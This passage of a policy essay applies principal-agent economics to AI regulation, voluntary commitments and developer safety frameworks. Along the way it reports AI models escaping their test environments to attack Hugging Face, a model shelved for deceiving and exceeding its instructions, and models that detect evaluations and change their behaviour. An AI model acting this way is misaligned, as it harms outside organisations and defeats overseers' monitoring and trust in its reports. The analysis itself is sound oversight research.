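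The committee has less autonomy than this suggests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also examined an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's requirements on quality management. It said the standard was based on a fundamentally different idea of risk.

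These reviews are some evidence that a regulator can delegate without losing its expertise. The Commission assessed the AI standards with its own staff, although it can hire consultants for such work, and reported that the February exercise gave it useful experience. But this is the Commission's own assessment, and the harder test is whether it would reject a finished standard that companies were waiting for.

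The committee's bias is much harder to judge. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of the committee's experts were from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent. It also argued that industry naturally has a central role because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards.

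The questionnaire is weak evidence because counting experts does not show who writes the text, and an "independent" consultant may have industry clients. The Commission holds no official figures on how many members work for industry, and the committee's document platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission, which is the principal in the delegation model, has therefore not collected the most obvious evidence about b.

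The EU funds some groups to counterbalance industry in standard-setting. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to a consumer organisation and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for their work on standards of all kinds, including AI. Such groups still complain about how long the process takes and how much it costs to take part. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

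The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. The ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that the substance of the standards gets a meaningful review before approval, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

By then the standards were well behind schedule, having been due by August 2025 according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. EN 18286, on quality management, seems to have been the first to reach the Official Journal for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance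 with Article 17 of the Act, which covers companies' quality management. The European Commission's undated *General FAQ* lists standards on risk management, data quality and human oversight as still in development.

The EU has also delayed the law's high-risk rules. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed to apply them only once standards and other support were available. In June 2026 the EU instead gave final approval to fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, replacing the earlier dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

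The Commission could have written the missing rules itself, since the Act allows it to issue "common specifications" when standards fall short. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. A regulator that leaves the details to a private committee therefore also gives that committee some control over the timetable, unless the regulator is prepared to write the rules itself when the committee is late.

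## Agency costs and shirking

The EU leaves the details of its AI law to a private committee, and the resulting agency costs include late standards and the time officials spend reviewing drafts. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, gave economists a standard way to count such costs. The paper is about companies whose managers own only some of the shares, and it divides agency costs into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee its own good conduct, for example by paying for an outside audit or accepting limits on its powers. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

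### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

A government that employs experts to test AI models or read the reports developers send it is paying for monitoring. If the developer hires the auditor, as the signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised to do, Jensen and Meckling would count the fee as bonding.

A developer can also bond itself by giving up something valuable. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of training for models it meant to release. It was also keeping its largest planned run of the same kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A developer that pauses training risks letting a competitor get ahead. But a guarantee is convincing only if a careless company would be unwilling to give it and outsiders can check that it is real, and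 outsiders could not easily tell whether the large run had been ready to start.

The residual loss is easy to overstate because it does not include every accident. It includes only losses that arise because the agent's decision differs from the one the principal would have wanted. If a developer tests a model as thoroughly as the government would have wanted and still misses a flaw, the resulting harm is not an agency cost.

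Jensen and Meckling argued that the agent often pays for all three parts of agency costs. Investors who expect a manager to waste money will offer less for the shares, so an owner who wants to sell some shares gains by offering guarantees first. The public has no similar way to protect itself from an AI developer. The victim of a cyberattack by an AI model may never have bought anything from the company that trained it, and so had no chance to demand a lower price in return for the risk. Developers therefore have less reason to offer guarantees to the public than to their investors, unless they fear regulation or want to reassure customers.

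### When doing less counts as shirking

An agent shirks when it knows what the principal wants and could do it, but puts in less effort than that requires. A poor result alone does not establish any of these three conditions.

Sometimes the agent cannot do better. Rost notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a developer might test a model at length and still get the wrong answer. One way to separate inability from shirking is to ask whether more money or time would have changed the result. If the best available test would have missed the problem too, the developer did not shirk by missing it, although releasing a model that nobody knew how to test may have been reckless.

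Priorities can also change. In 2023, AI companies made promises to the Biden administration at the White House. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' promises in place. A company that has since done less about bias in its models, for example, might be neglecting its promise or adapting to a government that no longer cares much about bias. Moving staff to a danger that looks more urgent is not shirking if the company does it openly and its total effort does not fall. Rewriting a safety framework to require less is not shirking either, but is closer to slippage.

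Other promises are so vague that a government that accepts them will find it very hard to show later that anyone shirked. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the 2023 promises and found no conditions for satisfactory conduct. The companies committed, for instance, to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children". The scope was also loose, because the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it required almost nothing of a company that never built one.

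### A safety test that mostly benefits other people

A company can shirk without bad intentions. If it pays for all of the effort and receives only part of the benefit, an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits can lead it to do too little.

Suppose a new AI model has a 1.6 percent chance of causing an accident that costs society $1 billion, and each week of testing halves that chance. A week of testing costs the developer $1.5 million in salaries and delay. If the accident happens, the developer bears 30 percent of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

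| Week of testing | Chance of an accident afterwards | Expected harm the week avoids | Developer's 30 percent share | Cost of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% | $8 million | $2.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Second | 0.4% | $4 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Third | 0.2% | $2 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Fourth | 0.1% | $1 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |

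A government that counts everyone's costs and benefits would want three weeks of testing, since a fourth would cost more than the harm it would avoid. The developer stops after one week. Two more weeks would have avoided $6 million of expected harm at a cost of $3 million, so the residual loss is $3 million.

In Jensen and Meckling's account, a manager who owns all of a firm's shares pays the full cost of a needlessly grand office. After selling 70 percent of the shares, the manager pays only 30 cents of each dollar spent and is likely to want a grander office.

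The government could order three weeks of testing if it could see how much testing the developer did. If it sees only whether an accident happens, it learns little. A model has a 99.2 percent chance of causing no accident after one week of testing and a 99.8 percent chance after three. Suppose the government initially thinks a developer is equally likely to test each model for one week or for three. After a hundred releases without an accident, it should put the chance that the developer tests for three weeks at only about 65 percent.

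Paying for inspections may help, but the cheapest arrangement usually leaves some shirking in place. Suppose an inspector who costs $500,000 gets the developer to test for two weeks, and the developer spends $200,000 on records to satisfy the inspector. The residual loss falls to $500,000, and the total agency cost falls from $3 million to $1.2 million. A stricter inspection costing $1.4 million might get the developer to test for the third week as well. That would eliminate the residual loss but raise the total to $1.6 million.

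The result depends heavily on the developer's share of the harm. The developer tests for a second week if it bears at least 37.5 percent and for a third if it bears at least 75 percent. The example also assumes that the company cares only about money and knows the odds of an accident. The first assumption is too harsh, because many people who test AI models want to prevent accidents whether or not their employer would pay for the damage. The second is too generous, because nobody can state the chance of an unprecedented accident to a tenth of a percent, and a manager under pressure to release a product has a reason to believe the lower estimates.

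### Measured and unmeasured work

A government or customer who cannot see all of a developer's effort may reward what is visible, such as scores on published safety tests. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that such rewards can make matters worse by drawing effort away from work that isn't measured. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests miss. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's time, and in some cases a fixed salary with no bonus works best.

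A hypothetical developer has ten safety engineers. Some work on dangers that published tests cover, and the others look for problems that those tests don't cover, such as weak monitoring inside the company. On either job, the first engineer finds ten flaws a year, the second finds nine more, the third eight more, and so on, because engineers find the easiest flaws first. If five engineers work on each job, they find 40 flaws a year on each, or 80 in total, which is the most that ten engineers can find.

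Now suppose that customers and officials start comparing developers by their published scores, so that fixing a flaw the tests cover is worth three times as much to the developer as fixing any other. The developer does best by putting eight engineers on the published tests and two on everything else. They find 52 flaws that the tests cover and 19 that they don't, for a total of 71. The developer's published record improves by 30 percent, but it finds 11 percent fewer flaws in total.

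Published tests can still be a good idea. If good scores brought in enough business for the developer to hire two more engineers, it would assign both to the unscored checks, where they would now find more, and the total would rise to 86. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the value of the reward depends on whether it increases total effort or only moves effort around. The reward seems more likely to only move effort around when the safety team's size is fixed and the company is hurrying towards a release.

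Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that nobody has to choose between them. A developer could give unscored checks to a separate team with its own budget, whose staff gain nothing from a higher published score. But the managers who set the two teams' budgets would still face that choice, and the rewards of a good score would still give them a reason to favor the scored work.

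### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed evidence on how well AI companies keep voluntary commitments comes from Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for dangers (external red-teaming). A company received a point for each question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that the answer was yes.

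Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about 240, so the agreement was much better than chance, but the scoring still depended a good deal on judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

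The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on dangers | 53% |
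| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for marking content is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the full score. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, which differ only because it scores the software company Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17 percent in the summary, which lists Palantir at zero, and 23 percent in the detailed results, which give Palantir full marks. The commitment ranks last on either figure.

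All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the product, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. This gap partly fits the multitasking argument, but it has more to do with what kind of company signed than with how the leading developers divided their effort. The five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Microsoft, the Forum's only other member at the time, did not report results. Neither did any of the ten other signatories, several of which mainly build products on other companies' models.

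Forum members averaged 74 percent overall and the others 41 percent. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or it may have attracted companies that were already doing the work. The same difficulty arises with the chemical industry's safety programme. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for a similar gap between the July and September signatories. They suspect that the commitments matched what the July group was already doing. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the promises increased anyone's effort.

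Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had earlier reached similar conclusions using a different method. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 she asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and marking content, but less evidence that they shared information or rewarded outsiders who reported flaws. Rost's 2026 ratings cover voluntary commitments as a single arrangement and do not compare developers.

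### Missing disclosure and missing effort

A zero in this scoring means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that sellers of good products will reveal their quality if they can do so cheaply and credibly. Buyers then assume the worst about sellers who say nothing, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose too. On this reasoning, a company that has kept its promise and can prove it should say so, and its silence is a reason for suspicion.

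A company's silence about a safety practice is stronger evidence that the practice is missing when the company would lose little by disclosing it. A bounty for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so almost every company that offers one will publicise it, except those that run theirs by invitation. A company with good protection for its model weights may keep quiet about it because the details would help a thief. Suppose that half of all companies offer bounties, half have good security, and none falsely claims either. If 95 percent of the companies that offer bounties disclose them, a company that mentions no bounty has only about a 5 percent chance of offering one. If 20 percent of those with good security describe it, a company that says nothing about its security still has a 44 percent chance of having good security.

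The eight companies' zeros for bounties are therefore stronger evidence of a lack of effort than the more numerous zeros for weight security. But companies could probably disclose more about security too. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three security questions, apparently without endangering itself.

Disclosure can also make a company look more diligent than it is. All 16 companies received a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta received a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report,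 perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Knowing whether they would have done it anyway would help most in judging effort, but outsiders would find that part of the report the hardest to check.

### OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had the best score in 2024, but in July 2026 its models escaped from their test environments and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other organisations. *The New York Times* later saw emails in which two employees had told top executives, months before the attacks, that they worried the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI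 ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* report.

The models' own behaviour also provided warning signs. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some indications that its models were exploiting security flaws and failed to act on others. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the company conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

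OpenAI disputes the suggestion that it does not take warnings seriously. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company considers every security report and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the *Times* report. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the company's findings and planned changes, and links to a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

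The executives' reply is the best evidence of shirking, because they gave the release date as their reason and did not say that better monitoring was impossible. The episode also resembles the example of the ten engineers. The tests were meant partly to measure the models' capabilities, and a developer can publish and advertise those scores, but monitoring the models during the tests produces no score to publish.

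Still, warnings from two employees are a small sample. A large company receives many warnings, and journalists look for the ones that came true. Anyone judging whether the executives were negligent would need to know how many similar warnings they received and how many were mistaken. OpenAI's explanation of the cause also leaves some room for honest ignorance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks.

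Other developers' experience can support either explanation. According to 杨's summary, Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed attacks by their own models on outside systems, which the companies had not known about at the time. The four developers, including OpenAI, may have made the same mistake because none of them understood the danger or because all of them were in a hurry. Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security prefers the second explanation for OpenAI, which he describes as a laboratory that grew extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. OpenAI has had the most incidents, according to 杨, but a company that searches its records more thoroughly will also find more.

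### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before the *Times* published its story about the emails, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive for OpenAI's standards and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

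OpenAI does not always put speed before safety. The executives put the release date first in their reply to the two employees, but the company also cancelled a major product a few weeks before its launch, at some loss to itself. It is therefore not neglecting every safety test.

The model of shared harm is consistent with both events. Customers who pay for an AI agent do not want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did, so releasing this agent would have caused much of the harm to the developer. Poor monitoring of an internal test mostly endangered other organisations. The incident had also raised OpenAI's share of the harm from another failure, since it now faced a lawsuit, worldwide publicity and attention from the White House. But OpenAI also knew far more about the danger in September than in the spring, so the change in its behaviour could be due to learning as much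 as to incentives. The two events are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear how far the decision guarantees good conduct. *The Wall Street Journal* reported it before OpenAI confirmed it, which is not how a company would normally send a public signal. The tests were OpenAI's own, and outsiders could not see how close earlier models had come to failing them.

Cancelling a launch also protects against a different danger from the one the employees described. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally. Cancelling a launch would not have stopped that model, but closer monitoring during testing might have. OpenAI's pause in training in August is therefore more relevant to the employees' complaint than its cancellation of a launch in September, although customers would notice only the cancellation.

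## Incomplete contracts and slippage

Shirking is easiest to recognise when the agent does too little of a clearly defined task. Many tasks are unclear because the people who wrote the agreement did not foresee the situation that arose. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. The agent can settle the open questions in its own favour without breaking any promise, or rewrite the promise when it becomes inconvenient. Both can lead to slippage, a shift in policy towards the agent's own goals.

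### Who decides what the agreement leaves open

No rule covers every case, because some events are too strange for anyone to plan for and planning for all the others would not be worthwhile. An agreement may also omit something important, such as running a safety test with real curiosity about the result, because no court could tell whether a party had done it. A promise from 2023 to test models before release gives little guidance on how to monitor a model that the company uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

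Somebody still has to decide what to do when the contract doesn't cover a situation. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this power residual control, and argued that owning something means having that power over it. One of their examples is an insurance salesperson's list of customers. An insurer that owns the list can pass the customers to somebody else, so the salesperson has less reason to look for people who will renew their policies. But if the salesperson owns it, the insurer has less reason to invest in customers the salesperson can take to a competitor. When a contract cannot specify the effort that matters more, control should go to the party who makes that effort.

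An AI developer owns its models and writes its own safety framework, so it decides almost everything that its promises and the law leave open. A government that wants a different decision has to persuade the developer, offer it an incentive or pass a law.

### Private prisons

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used residual control in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) to ask when a government should hire a private company rather than do the work itself. Their main example was prisons. A contract can specify the size of a cell, but it cannot easily specify a guard's good judgement about when to use force. A contractor that hires cheaper guards and trains them less may keep to the contract while the prison becomes more violent.

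Suppose a private prison contractor can save 5 by cutting training, and the cut would lose the public 8. The contractor makes the cut because it keeps the savings and bears none of the loss, and society is worse off by 3. It would make the same cut if the public lost 80. A prison manager employed by the government would need permission to make the cut, and a government that knew about the damage would refuse.

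Public management has the opposite weakness. If another change would save 5 and cost the public 1, society would gain 4, but a manager who keeps little of the saving has little reason to look for it. Managers also have little reason to look for improvements, because the government can adopt an employee's idea and keep most of the benefit, whereas a contractor can ask for more money in return for a better prison.

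Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that the case for public provision is stronger when cost cuts that the contract doesn't rule out do serious harm and innovation matters little. They found this case reasonably persuasive for prisons, but thought private companies should usually collect rubbish. AI safety is hard to classify because both the harm from cost cuts and the need for innovation may be large. A developer that cuts back on monitoring saves money at once and may leave other people to bear the damage, but society also needs better ways to monitor AI models, and developers are well placed to invent them. A government can also replace a prison contractor when the contract ends, but it didn't hire the AI developers and can't replace them this way.

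### A vague law and a surprise

*Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) applies the same idea to regulation. In its model, a legislature passes a vague law, and something unexpected then makes the law stricter or laxer in practice than the legislature intended. Either the government or a body chosen by the industry writes supplementary rules to correct the deviation. Whoever writes those rules has residual control over the law.

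A single number represents the level of regulation, which one can think of as its strictness. The rule-writer would like to move from the current level to its preferred level, A. But changing rules is costly, and more so for a rigid organisation than for a nimble one. Before any bargaining, the rule-writer changes the level by

(A − current level) / (1 + rigidity).

Grajzl and Murrell assume that the industry is less rigid than the government because it knows its own practices and works with fewer formalities.

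Suppose the government prefers a level of 1 and has a rigidity of 3, while the industry prefers 0.6 and has a rigidity of 1. If the surprise leaves the level at 1.8, the government changes it by (1 − 1.8)/4 = −0.2 and ends at 1.6. The industry changes it by (0.6 − 1.8)/2 = −0.6 and ends at 1.2, which is much closer to the government's goal despite the industry's bias. The total loss is the squared distance from 1 plus the rigidity times the squared change. It is 0.40 when the industry writes the rules and 0.48 when the government does, because the industry's closer final level outweighs the greater loss from its larger change.

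If there is no surprise and the level stays at 1, the government leaves it unchanged and the industry lowers it to 0.8, a change that is pure slippage.

The first case favours the industry because the surprise made the law too strict, and the industry already wanted to loosen it. If the surprise had left the level at 0.6, the government would have raised it to 0.7 and the industry would have done nothing. Surprises that leave the rules too lax may be more common in AI, since a new ability can create a danger that existing rules do not address.

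### Bargaining over the rules

In practice, governments and industries negotiate. An industry can offer the government something, such as political support, in return for gentler rules, but if the industry writes the rules, the government has to offer it something in return for stricter ones. Grajzl and Murrell assume that the two sides agree on whatever is best for them jointly and split the gain equally. Under both arrangements, negotiation then moves the rules towards the midpoint between the two sides' preferences, here 0.8, and the only difference is how far the rules move.

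| Level after the surprise | Rule-writer | Result before bargaining | Result after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Government | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| 1.8 | Industry | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | Government | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | Industry | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | Government | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | Industry | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Bargaining moderates a biased industry, and in the last case the industry's rules end up closer to 1 than the government's. But this happens only if the government can offer something the industry wants. Consumers are not part of the negotiations, so the result leans towards the industry whoever writes the rules.

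Now suppose that consumers prefer a level of 1.4 and that the government prefers 1 because it gives their wishes and the industry's equal weight. Grajzl and Murrell's formulas then imply that self-regulation is better for society if the surprises have a standard deviation above 0.2, but that the government would choose it only if the standard deviation were above about 0.53. Between these values, the government keeps control even though delegating would be better for society. It does so because it receives concessions from the industry when it writes the rules and has to make them when it delegates. These concessions matter to the government but cancel out for society as a whole.

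A government that cares mainly about the industry can make the opposite mistake and delegate too readily. With these numbers, this can happen only if the government gives consumers less than a fifth of the weight. Grajzl and Murrell therefore conclude that inefficient government regulation is more frequent than inefficient self-regulation.

"More frequent" here refers to combinations of conditions in a model, and Grajzl and Murrell did not count real cases. The result also depends on the industry being more flexible than the government, and they note that an equally flexible government would serve society just as well as self-regulation. Their data on alcohol advertising in 77 countries fit another prediction, that countries with English-style common law use more self-regulation. The data support their account of which governments delegate, but do not show that delegating worked.

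In one of Grajzl and Murrell's cases, self-regulation seems to have outlasted its purpose. American laws of the 1930s let boards of growers and handlers limit the amount of fruit and vegetables reaching the market. Grajzl and Murrell think this made sense in the Depression, when the effects of any new rule were very uncertain and the public broadly agreed that farm incomes had to rise. But the number of these programmes grew from 17 in the 1930s to 48 in 1981, and they judge that those added in the 1950s and 1960s did not serve society well. A government that leaves AI rules to developers because the technology is new may likewise have trouble taking them back once the technology is familiar.

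The model also leaves out most of the agency problems that matter for AI. Grajzl and Murrell set aside the difficulty of holding officials to account and the difficulty a self-regulatory organisation has in controlling its own members. In their model, everyone sees the surprise as soon as it happens, whereas an AI developer may learn of a new danger months before any official does. The model also gives the industry one preferred level, although AI developers compete and may differ widely. Finally, the industry's rules in the model complete an existing law, which fits California's requirement to publish a framework but not the promises made at the White House.

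### Open terms in safety frameworks

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may release a model with dangerous capabilities only after its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not define "sufficiently". An internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and top management can reject its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework is not much of a commitment.

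Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses similar terms. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause various kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge such arguments. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate.

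A developer can have honest reasons for using vague terms. If its framework fixes every test in advance, it may have to choose between following its rules and testing well. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that its staff had replaced some placeholder tests named in its policy with tests they considered better. On one reading, they should have amended the policy first.

Other clauses make a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

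Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong safety case, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If competitors have one or soon will, Anthropic promises to delay until it matches their precautions, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments. "Highly capable" means that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or is dramatically accelerating AI progress.

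The two approaches have opposite effects when a developer is unsure what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's duty remains in force until the company can confirm that a competitor has been careless. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when the company has good evidence about its competitors, and one careless competitor with a highly capable model keeps both promises from applying. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision with the company.

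Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a looser clause. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

A developer's right to amend its framework gives it the most control. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a duty is ending until the day it ends. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also address legal requirements in separate documents, so a state may be unable to enforce some promises in their voluntary frameworks.

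### How Anthropic changed its policy

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

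The 2025 revisions were modest by comparison. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, because it thought the levels did not group neatly enough.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard had not covered attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. Eight days after the change, it released Claude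 Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

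Anthropic took on new duties at the same time. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets, "not hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. Companies evidently do sometimes meet non-binding goals, though in this case Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

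Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a report. It also lets the company share the full report with as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance had access. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

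### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. The company had adopted five criteria for inclusion, including that the harm be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and judged that persuasion did not meet them. It said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It also moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a lower category for further research. The same revision added the clause about competitors.

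Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument about persuasion unconvincing. He argued that OpenAI is still responsible even though society may need to respond to persuasive AI. He pointed out that the earlier framework's most serious level covered a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. It is hard to see why the harm from such a model would not be severe.

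Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction when it revised its framework twice in 2025. The February version recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability and addressed the possibility that a model might deceive its developer. In September the company added harmful manipulation to the capabilities the framework covers, defined as a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a scale that could do severe damage. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models, which it had found could also be risky.

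OpenAI began another rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the rewrite to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

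By then OpenAI had tightened its practices. Automated detectors now examine the internal activity of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

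### A test for slippage

A revision is justified if a principal who knew everything the developer knew would have approved it. This is hard to judge, partly because a developer can have a good reason to revise a rule and still revise it too far. In Grajzl and Murrell's model, if a surprise leaves the level of regulation at 1.3, an industry that prefers 0.6 will lower it to 0.95. The drop from 1.3 to 1 corrects a real error, and the further drop to 0.95 is slippage.

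Outsiders rarely know everything the developer knows, but they can check whether a revision reduces a duty that was about to become burdensome. A change that tightens a burdensome rule is unlikely to be slippage, since the developer gains little from it. OpenAI's new monitoring passes this check easily. When a change loosens a rule, outsiders can ask what the developer had learned since writing the old one, and whether it would have made the same change if the old rule had been no burden.

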